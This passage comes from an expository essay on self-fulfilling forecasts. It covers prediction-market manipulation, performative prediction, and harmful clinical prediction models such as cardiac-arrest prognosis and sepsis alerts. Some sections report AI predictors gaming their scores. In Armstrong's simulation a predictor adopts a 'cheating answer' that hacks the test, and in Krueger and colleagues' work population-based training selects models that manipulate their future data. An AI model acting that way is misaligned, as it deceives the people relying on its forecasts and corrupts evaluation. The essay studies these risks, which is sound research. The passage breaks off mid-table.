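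The proof of this impossibility result uses an f constructed for the purpose, and the error it shows to be unavoidable is small, about 0.013 times the steepness of f when influence is weak. Some rule might therefore still keep errors modest in practice, though Oesterheld and colleagues do not give one for three outcomes.

### Betting on events that one can influence

McCarthy's assumption also excluded forecasters who influence the event directly. Once a forecaster has announced a probability p, the expected Brier loss is p² + (1 − 2p)q, where q is the probability of the event. If p is below one half, anything that makes the event less likely lowers the expected loss, whether or not the forecast caused the change. People who bet on an event have a similar stake in its outcome.

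Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled a company whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Optimists bet on success and then work to help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and work against it. Their efforts partly cancel out. With two equally cautious traders, the remaining effort favours success when the market probability of success is below one half, and failure when it is above. In this model, the manipulation makes the outcome less predictable, unlike manipulation by an agent minimising its Brier loss. They left it to others to measure how much manipulation occurs in practice.

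In three cases from 2026, people acted on an event directly, or were in a position to, rather than influencing it through a forecast. In the first, readings from a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped on two evenings in April. The betting site Polymarket used the sensor to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that successful bets on the two days paid $14,000 and $20,000. The national weather service complained to the police of tampering, but nobody had confirmed the cause. Anyone who heated the sensor would have changed the reading used to settle the bets without changing the weather.

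The second case is George Santos, a former US congressman who bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* describes how he first bet that he would go, then sold at a profit after posting about what to wear. He later insisted in a video that he would attend, and about 40 minutes afterwards began betting that he would not. On the day of the speech, he posted that he was watching from an airport. In July he agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay an equal penalty and accept a three-year trading ban. The regulator found that he could influence the event and had made misleading statements to move the market price, but it did not find that he had missed the speech on purpose.

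The evidence of interference is weakest in the third case. CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that the betting site Kalshi suspended three political candidates for trading on their own elections. A candidate can easily lose on purpose, but two of the three had placed trades worth less than $100 each, so they had little reason to try.

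## Can a predictor influence events without aiming to?

The agency that announced a zero chance of default knew how lenders would react and picked the figure with the best expected score. Most statistical models don't plan this way. Developers fit them to past outcomes, without giving them information about how lenders or doctors will act on the results. Such a model can still influence the events it predicts. Whether it does so in ways that improve its score depends on how developers train it and choose between versions of it.

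### Deploy, observe, refit

When a model's predictions become less accurate, developers usually retrain it on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when the model itself changed the outcomes it predicts. The developer deploys a model, observes the outcomes that follow, and refits the model to minimise loss on them. The new model then changes the outcomes again, and the cycle repeats.

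In the company example with an influence of k = 0.5, f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5(p − 0.4). Suppose the agency rates many similar companies. It first gives each a default probability of 0.2, and in each later round it announces the default rate it observed in the previous round.

| Round | Forecast | True default rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
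| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.2375 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

Each round halves the distance to 0.4, so the agency approaches the correct forecast without estimating its influence. But its expected loss rises, because each refit makes the next round's defaults harder to predict, even though it is the best response to the previous round's defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced two terms for the difference. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes that this model has produced. It is *performatively optimal*, as before, if it has the lowest expected loss after allowing for its own effect on outcomes. In symbols, let θ stand for a model's settings, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on data z, and D(θ) for the distribution of data after its deployment. Then

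- a stable θ\* minimises the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ\*);
- an optimal θ\* minimises the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

The first definition compares models on the same data, while in the second the data change with each model. When the forecast is a single probability scored by the Brier loss, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the company example, a forecast of 0.4 is stable, with a loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 0 is optimal, with a loss of 0.20.

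Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable and optimal models with two types of biased coin. The model forecasts a probability of heads of 1/2 + θ for one type and 1/2 − θ for the other. The true probabilities are 1/2 + μ + εθ and 1/2 − μ − εθ, where ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model gives the first type a 0.75 chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model gives it 0.83, although the true chance is then only 0.77. It exaggerates the difference between the two types because this makes both more predictable.

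### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if outcomes do not react too strongly to the model. The condition is that ε is smaller than γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

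With the Brier loss and a single probability, β and γ are both 2, so repeated correction converges if the slope of f stays strictly between −1 and 1. The company example meets this condition, but the election with the very strong underdog effect does not, because its slope was −1.5. Repeated correction there ended in forecasts swinging between 0 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. A jump in the reaction to the forecast is enough to make it fail. Under the social-distancing rule from the Covid-19 example, no forecast is stable. A forecaster who repeats the last outcome will alternate forever between predicting no outbreak when one occurs and predicting an outbreak when none does. A forecast of one half is still performatively optimal, with a loss of 0.25, and it makes an outbreak certain under this rule.

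When a stable model exists, it does not always score nearly as well as the optimal one. If the loss is sufficiently curved, the distance between the two models is at most proportional to ε. For the Brier loss and a single event, this bound equals the steepest slope of f. In the company example the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, so the guarantee is useful mainly where influence is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and they developed methods for seeking the optimum directly.

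Those methods need information that ordinary retraining does not collect. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it has produced and seeing whether it changes. Checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each judged on the data that alternative would produce, which usually means exploring how the world responds to many different models. Retraining alone does not include this exploration, so it tends to leave the agency at 0.4 even though 0 would score better.

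A calibrated forecaster can also miss the optimum. Calibration means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that pass demanding calibration tests, even when those forecasts shape outcomes. But these tests don't account for the better scores a forecaster could get by steering people's behaviour.

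### Armstrong's simulation

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, simulated several predictors on the same artificial problem. On each turn, a predictor outputs a number between −5 and 5 as its prediction. The outcome is a random number whose average and spread both depend on the prediction, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

The average outcome equals the announcement at −2 and at 4. Repeatedly correcting the announcement to match the average outcome moves it towards 4, near which the outcome responds with a slope of about −0.8, and away from −2, near which the slope is 2. Armstrong also added a cheating answer at about 2.5, which gives perfect accuracy and represents an output that hacks the test or tricks the people running it.

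The simplest predictor did not account for its own influence. Its first forecast was random, and each later forecast was the average of the outcomes so far. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs, the forecast settled at 4, where it matched the average outcome, but the outcomes were so scattered that the loss was 16. In the remaining runs, the forecast fell with the outcomes until it reached the limit of −5 and stayed there, with a loss of 9. As in the company example, the predictor's loss was lower while it was learning than after it had settled.

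Another predictor could announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 turns trying them all and then kept to the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the others, and both gave a loss of 1. When Armstrong allowed 101 values, spaced a tenth apart, the predictor found the best legitimate answer, −2.5, which had a loss of 0.25. It also found the cheating answer, 2.5, which had zero loss, and announced only that from then on.

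A fourth design, the counterfactual oracle, learned only from the random turns on which the program replaced the oracle's announcement with a zero. It settled on a forecast of 1. Its reported loss was nearly zero, but unlike the other losses, this figure excludes the outcome's variance, which was 1.

Armstrong drew the response curve to bring out these behaviours, so the percentages apply to his curve and not to forecasting in general. Two results should hold more widely. First, a predictor can have a large influence even when it ignores that influence. The simplest predictor did so, and it drove the average outcome to −8 in nearly a third of runs. Second, a predictor can cheat without understanding people or itself. The one that cheated only recorded which announcements had scored well, which was enough for it to exploit the cheating answer once that was among its options.

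### Selecting among models

Developers can accidentally test the effects of many different forecasts when they run several models and keep those with the best results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this type of selection teaches models to change their own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a system would not learn to respond to it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

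In one prediction test, a model forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness on the next turn. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces it later.

Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never used this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of models from the best-scoring fifth. Models were still scored on accuracy, but in large populations they often made the false prediction. A model that had made it on the previous turn faced an easier problem when the scores were compared, so it was more likely to be copied.

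Their other test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn. Training counted only the current reward, so the agent should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation, even when selection took place after every turn. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the last turn, so it tends to have a high current reward.

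The same confusion arose without a population when an agent was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The test involved actions rather than forecasts, but a forecaster that gives similar answers to similar questions could make the same mistake, crediting today's forecast with an easily predicted outcome that last week's forecast had brought about.

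Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click on. Showing simulated users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also shifted users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

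Users also changed under ordinary training because of how the simulation worked. Among equally accurate recommenders, users changed more with selection than without it, but only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that level, they changed less with selection. This suggests that a model must be fairly good at its task before selection can favour its influence, though the recommender was a very small network and the users were simulated.

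As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the models through separate copies of the environment, so that the next model to arrive got the benefit of the previous model's influence. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to about its level under ordinary training, with some exceptions in small populations. But it did not work well in the recommender simulation.

Later research has studied parts of this problem in language models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) examines models trained on text that earlier models generated. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse from one generation to the next, depending on the political lean of the original human text. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines conversations, where a model's replies affect what users ask next and so change the data that evaluators use to judge the model. These effects do not show that a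 model learned to cause them in order to score better.

Training a language model as a forecaster comes closer to the conditions of Krueger's prediction test. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training GPT-OSS-120B by reinforcement learning, with a proper scoring rule as the only reward. This reward gives no advantage to influencing events if the questions are already settled, but it favours influence as well as accuracy if people read the forecasts and act on them before the outcome is known.

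### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

In 2019, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about a powerful prediction machine, started a dispute over whether a machine trained only for accuracy would learn to steer events. John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that he doubted such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He argued that its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic whose predictions usually come true, but that it would have no reason to identify that device with itself. People do not understand neuroscience just because they have brains, and Maxwell thought a machine would likewise have to learn about itself by observation. He added that it could not take its own prediction into account while still working out what to predict.

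Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a Predict-O-Matic with a separate description of how the Predict-O-Matic makes predictions would be storing the same information twice. A simpler machine would use its own prediction process both to make predictions and to model the Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell answered that a model's training data usually contain nothing about the model, so there may be no second copy to remove. Hubinger's argument therefore depends on whether the machine needs to model itself, which is likely only if people consult it often and its answers affect what it must predict.

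Lukas Finnveden based his objection on how training selects among models, not on a preference for simple ones. He considered a machine whose predictions affect the data that its developers use to train it. If training produced a version that could reason correctly about its own behaviour and find fixed points, he argued, it would favour that version because its predictions come true. He agreed with Maxwell about a machine trained only on data that it could not affect and then left unchanged. The results on retraining partly support Finnveden. Retraining leads to fixed points if reactions to the predictions are mild, but it doesn't tend to select the most predictable one.

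*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would influence events without aiming to. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks a machine what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. According to this argument, the machine would come to give whichever answer was easier to get right.

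The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the machine predicts a denouncement 70 per cent of the time and support 30 per cent of the time, and each prediction comes true. The training data will contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so training the machine to match the data does not push it to change them, even if support is easier to predict in detail. The author still expects some drift towards simpler predictions, because learning methods favour simple patterns. The correction applies to a single machine that learns to match its data. If developers ran many copies and kept the most accurate, as in population-based training, they would favour copies that made the easier prediction more often.

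In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell himself later described ways in which a machine with no sense of itself could still make self-fulfilling predictions. In one, the machine treats some predictor, possibly itself, as always right. It works out the result X′ of that predictor announcing X, then the result of announcing X′ instead, and continues until the announcement and the result agree. In another, the machine simulates itself simulating itself, and so on, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power. Each layer then predicts how people would respond to the prediction of the layer below it.

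His most ordinary scenario needs only repeated use. The operators keep asking the same question, and each time the machine takes into account how people reacted to its last answer, until the answer stops changing. Demski gave a similar example in the discussion of Maxwell's first post, in which a person and a machine reach a fixed point that neither is looking for. The person often asks the machine what they will do next and often does what it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, so the machine's predictions improve, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become established.

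In all these scenarios, the machine or its users feed a forecast into f and use the result as the next forecast, as in retraining. So here too, the process may never settle if people react too strongly. After trying to explain the first scenario in more detail, Maxwell conceded that he no longer thought it was certain to happen. The process can move a forecast a long way, but it doesn't compare fixed points by how predictable they are, and where it ends depends on where it started.

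### What historical data leave open

Many predictors learn only from historical data before people start using their predictions. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data contain no cases in which the predictor's answer affected the outcome. Several objectives would therefore have produced equally good results in training. The predictor might have learned to report its honest probabilities, to maximise its expected score, or to predict what would happen if nobody heard its answer. These objectives lead to different predictions only when people start acting on the answers.

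Suppose event A has a probability of 0.8 if the predictor announces 0.8, and 0.3 if it announces 0.3. A predictor that maximises its expected score would announce 0.8, because its expected Brier loss would be 0.16 rather than 0.21. One that simply reports honest probabilities could announce either, since both answers are correct, so something else must determine which it gives. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, because both types of predictor must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must then do a further calculation that has no benefit in training. This reason weakens if later training rewards the further calculation.

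Historical data also don't determine whether the predictor considers each question separately. A predictor that tried to maximise its accuracy summed over all future questions might give a worse answer now so that people would ask it more questions later, and easier ones. One that tried to minimise its total error might discourage people from asking questions at all. A predictor that aims for its past forecasts to prove accurate, and can act after making them, has a reason to make them come true. Rubi and Johannes thought it plausible that many training methods produce predictors that consider each question separately, but they knew of no way to guarantee this.

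*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) likewise suggests that a model trained on historical data could start to influence outcomes once it is in use and has learned that it can. It adds that developers might build powerful models by a method other than gradient-based updates, so the reassuring results for plain gradient descent would not apply then. Population-based training already combines gradient descent with one such method, copying whole models according to their scores.

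## Can an accurate forecast do more harm than a wrong one?

Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who is willing to give a charity up to £2 million and has already written a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the size of the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing, and a charity that predicts £0 receives nothing.

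If the charity predicts £1 million instead, it is wrong by £1 and receives £999,999. Correcting that £1 error would mean giving up almost £1 million. If a more generous donor gave £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction would be £2 million, and the charity would receive that amount. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case. The accurate forecast need not resemble what would have happened without a forecast, or what anybody wants to happen.

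Armstrong himself finds such a donor very implausible, because people usually think their donations through and a prediction would not sway them so easily. The response function shows how special the case is. Suppose the donor moves only part of the way towards the prediction P and then subtracts £1, so that the gift is

1,000,000 + k(P − 1,000,000) − 1.

The accurate prediction is then 1,000,000 − 1/(1 − k). This is £999,998 if k is 0.5, and still £999,000 if k is 0.999. It falls to zero only when k is within a millionth of 1, so a small perversity does great damage only if the donor follows the prediction almost pound for pound.

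A forecast can do damage more easily if it prompts a drastic change of plan. In another of Armstrong's examples, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks a capable AI system to predict next year's profit. The system predicts zero. The owner concludes that it has foreseen a serious problem and closes the company, so the profit is indeed zero.

### When better ranking means worse care

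Hospitals often treat a patient if the predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) asked when such a policy harms patients and whether the usual checks on accuracy would reveal the harm.

A hypothetical medical centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones who benefited from it, and the centre still gives it to patients who don't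 benefit. The untreated patients now die sooner than before, which widens the survival gap that the model predicted.

Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a survival model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every survivor had a higher forecast than every patient who died. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model could greatly overstate everyone's chances and still have a perfect AUC.

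The AUC can rise as patients do worse. Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients and treats everyone. Survival is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and a model forecasts both figures correctly. The hospital then stops treating patients whose forecast is below 0.5, and survival in group B falls to 0.2.

| | Everyone treated | Only group A treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in group A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
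| Survival in group B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Expected Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.22 |

At first, group A has 60 per cent of the survivors and 40 per cent of the deaths. A random survivor comes from A and a random patient who died comes from B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They come from the same group with probability 0.48, and these ties count half, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After the change, group A has three quarters of the survivors and one third of the deaths, and the AUC rises to about 0.71, although group B has lost half its survivors. The Brier loss also improves because deaths in group B have become easier to predict, even though the forecast of 0.4 for that group is now too high.

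If the hospital refits the model to the new data, the forecast for group B becomes 0.2. This is the only fixed point, because any forecast up to 0.5 leads to survival of 0.2 and any higher forecast leads to 0.4. A forecast of 0.51 would be wrong by 0.11, but twice as many patients in group B would survive. The accurate forecast therefore does more harm than the wrong one, and further retraining will not correct the problem.

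The hospital mistakenly used a forecast of survival *with* treatment as a reason to withhold treatment. A conditional forecast would have shown that survival in group B was 0.4 with treatment and 0.2 without. Harm here is measured against treating everyone. To decide whom to treat if it could treat only half its patients, the hospital would also need to know how many patients in group A would survive without treatment.

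### Which policies are harmful?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model with a given threshold "self-fulfilling" if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. Unlike the usual definition, theirs concerns only how well the model ranks patients. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

Their main results assume one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome, and one feature with two values, such as fast or slow tumour growth. The hospital previously ignored this feature and treated either everyone or no one. It now treats only patients whose forecast exceeds the threshold, which means one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

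Under these assumptions, they prove that if the hospital selects patients with a good prognosis and the treatment never reduces anyone's chances, the model is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the hospital has stopped treating a group that benefited. A policy can also do harm by giving a group a treatment that makes them worse. None of these conditions depends on how accurate the model was on historical data, so accuracy there doesn't guarantee that using the model will help patients.

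Only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. But how to interpret that change depends on what the hospital did before and which patients the model selects.

| Patients selected for treatment | Previous policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
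| High risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the first row, patients with a good prognosis receive the same care as before, so if the AUC rises, patients with a poor prognosis must be doing even worse. In the last row, high-risk patients receive a new treatment. If the AUC falls, the treatment has lowered their risk, making them harder to tell apart from low-risk patients.

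Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also found such models when the treatment helped one group and harmed the other. The simulations show that the problem can occur without unusual conditions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals. The theorems do not yet cover models with many features or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, both of which are common in medicine. The closest real example the researchers mention is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from futile treatment, but they do not show that its use has harmed anyone.

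### Models that stay calibrated

Good calibration, like good ranking, does not show that a model helps patients. Calibration does reveal a change in the two-group example, where the model forecasts survival of 0.4 in group B and the survival rate is only 0.2. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on historical data and remains calibrated after the hospital starts using it, it has not improved anyone's treatment. For every group, the hospital either treats patients as it did before or has changed a treatment that makes no difference to the outcome.

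When each group has its own forecast and the model was calibrated before doctors used it, the forecast for a group equals its old survival rate. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast also equals the new survival rate. The two rates must therefore be equal, so the model has not changed how many patients survive. It has not helped doctors choose treatments, though it might still help a family prepare for a death.

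Losing calibration is not a sign of success either. If survival in group B had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of falling to 0.2, the forecast would have been wrong by the same amount. Someone monitoring the model would need to check the direction of the error and rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. Once the hospital refits the model to forecast 0.2, even this warning disappears, because the refitted model is calibrated on the latest data and will stay so as long as the hospital keeps withholding treatment.

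Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize American and European drug regulators for proposing to monitor mainly predictive performance. They recommend a cluster randomized trial, which would give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment.

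Such models may be less accurate by ordinary measures. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that fixing a treatment's effect at its causal value, instead of fitting it freely, can reduce predictive accuracy. Models often associate blood-pressure drugs with higher risk, even though the drugs lower it, presumably because doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk. This association can help identify who will fall ill, but it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug. The paper proposes using a flexible model for a patient's first risk estimate and a separate causal model for later changes in treatment.

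### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The best-studied medical example of a forecast that may cause the death it predicts comes from intensive care. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may restart a patient's heart, but the patient may remain in a coma because the brain has gone without oxygen. If tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death among patients treated after resuscitation.

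Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* with Hans, a 62-year-old who dies after his treatment is withdrawn. They think withdrawing treatment can be highly reasonable in a case like his. But if his prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from it, because without treatment Hans dies whether the prognosis was right or wrong.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered with continued treatment. They studied 2,391 adults who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at a single centre between 2010 and 2022. Of the total, 620 woke and survived to leave hospital, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive when they left. The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support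 from 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited treatment for some of them.

A panel of 38 international experts reviewed the uncertain cases in groups of three or four. They saw the brain scans and recordings and could ask for details from the medical records. Each expert then estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if life support had continued.

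| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | Every expert agreed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| At least 5% | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| At least 10% | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

The 63.8 per cent figure is less alarming than it may look, because one expert putting the chance at 1 per cent was enough for a patient to be counted. The median estimate was below 1 per cent. These figures suggest that most of the patients would have died or remained unconscious anyway, but that a minority had a chance many families would want to know about.

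The experts' estimates could be too high or too low. Without telling the experts, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, and no expert put any of these patients' chances at 25 per cent or less. The researchers had no comparable test for the patients who died. The experts knew those patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistaken forecasts. Each death after withdrawal seems to confirm that the prognosis was poor, so doctors may become more pessimistic about the next similar patient. If researchers counted every uncertain death as a possible recovery, the proportion of good outcomes would rise from 26 to 86 per cent, a range too wide to guide treatment.

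A more direct approach is to study patients whose doctors did not withdraw treatment. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All had been comatose for at least three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome and 68 had a poor one, including 43 who had died.

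In tests from the first week, some warning signs also appeared in patients who went on to do well. The pupils and corneas failed to respond in 5 of 29 such patients, a false-positive rate of 17 per cent, and the rate for a severely abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) was about 11 per cent. In the second week, using the latest results, these rates fell to 3 per cent and zero. No patient with two or more unfavourable signs at that stage had a good outcome. But the sample was small, and for one pair of signs, an abnormal EEG and a high blood level of a protein released by damaged nerve cells, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate extended to 17 per cent.

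Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because treatment was withdrawn early. On every sign measured, these patients looked at least as bad as those who had done poorly with continued treatment. A statistical model gave 27 of the 30 with complete data at least a 90 per cent chance of a poor outcome. This is evidence against widespread premature withdrawal at these hospitals. But doctors and families knew the test results of patients in the main study, which may have affected those patients' later care.

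Evidence from elsewhere supports the reassuring result. Goetze and colleagues cite large studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was rare or absent. In those studies, no recommended pair of unfavourable signs wrongly predicted a poor outcome. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recovery among patients whose doctors continued treatment despite poor findings.

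The timing of the forecasts helps reconcile the German and Pittsburgh-led studies. In Elmer and colleagues' cohort, half the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest. The German study included only patients who were still comatose after three days, and its most reliable forecasts came in the second week. The danger of a self-fulfilling prognosis therefore seems greatest when doctors act early or rely on a single sign, and much smaller when they wait and several signs agree.

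### Models that undermine their own accuracy

A forecast can also prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warned that doctors' responses to a model's predictions may change the pattern of outcomes in the data. The model can then appear to be getting less accurate because the treatment it prompted worked.

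Suppose two equally large groups of patients have risks of 0.6 and 0.4 of developing a complication without preventive treatment. A model forecasts both risks correctly. The hospital treats the group whose forecast is above 0.5, which lowers that group's risk to 0.4. This prevents a third of the group's complications, but the model's AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so it now ranks patients no better than chance.

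If the hospital refits the model, the new model will forecast 0.4 for everyone. No one will then be above the threshold, so the hospital will stop the treatment and the high-risk group's complication rate will rise again. Retraining therefore removes the benefit of the original forecasts, unlike in the survival example, where it preserved the harm.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published model based on health records to simulate how treating patients in response to predictions affects a model's measured accuracy. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they assigned a treatment with some probability, and the treatment prevented the adverse outcome with some probability. As the two probabilities approached 1, the AUC dropped significantly, although the model was just as able to identify patients who would have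 fallen ill without treatment. Ansari et al. warn that hospitals might respond to such a drop by altering or abandoning effective models.

Hospitals could check a model by withholding its forecasts for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this may put those patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. They propose estimating how many events the model has prevented and adding them to the number observed. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without the alert. Treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 30 of these cases, so only 10 patients fall ill and 90 alerts look false. Adding back the 30 prevented cases shows that the alerts were right about 40 patients.

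This correction worked well in their simulations, where ordinary measures were badly wrong. When the proportion of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65 per cent of its true value. But to use the correction, hospitals must know how well the treatment works, and they cannot test whether their estimate misses some difference between treated and untreated patients. If they overestimated the effect, a poor model would look good.

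Other evidence also comes largely from simulation. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate what happens when hospitals act on a model's predictions and then retrain it. In the simulation, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, its ability to identify patients who would not die. They also simulated several models in use together, and found no updating method that always preserved performance. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that using one model to change care can also affect the accuracy of others.

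Records from real hospitals are harder to interpret. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of models that predict this life-threatening reaction to infection, found only three studies that reported accuracy after deployment. Accuracy fell markedly in two and improved in one. The falls could mean that treatment was working or that the models did not suit the new patients.

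To settle this, researchers need to compare how patients fare with and without the model. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that only a few randomized trials have done so, and that many AI warning systems have not reduced deaths. So a hospital can't assume that a model is saving lives because its accuracy is falling.

Some models are inaccurate. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Missing a case can delay treatment and needless alerts can distract staff, though these figures measure the model's accuracy, not harm to patients.

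The table gives one example of each combination, judging accuracy by what happened after people had acted on the forecast.

| | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
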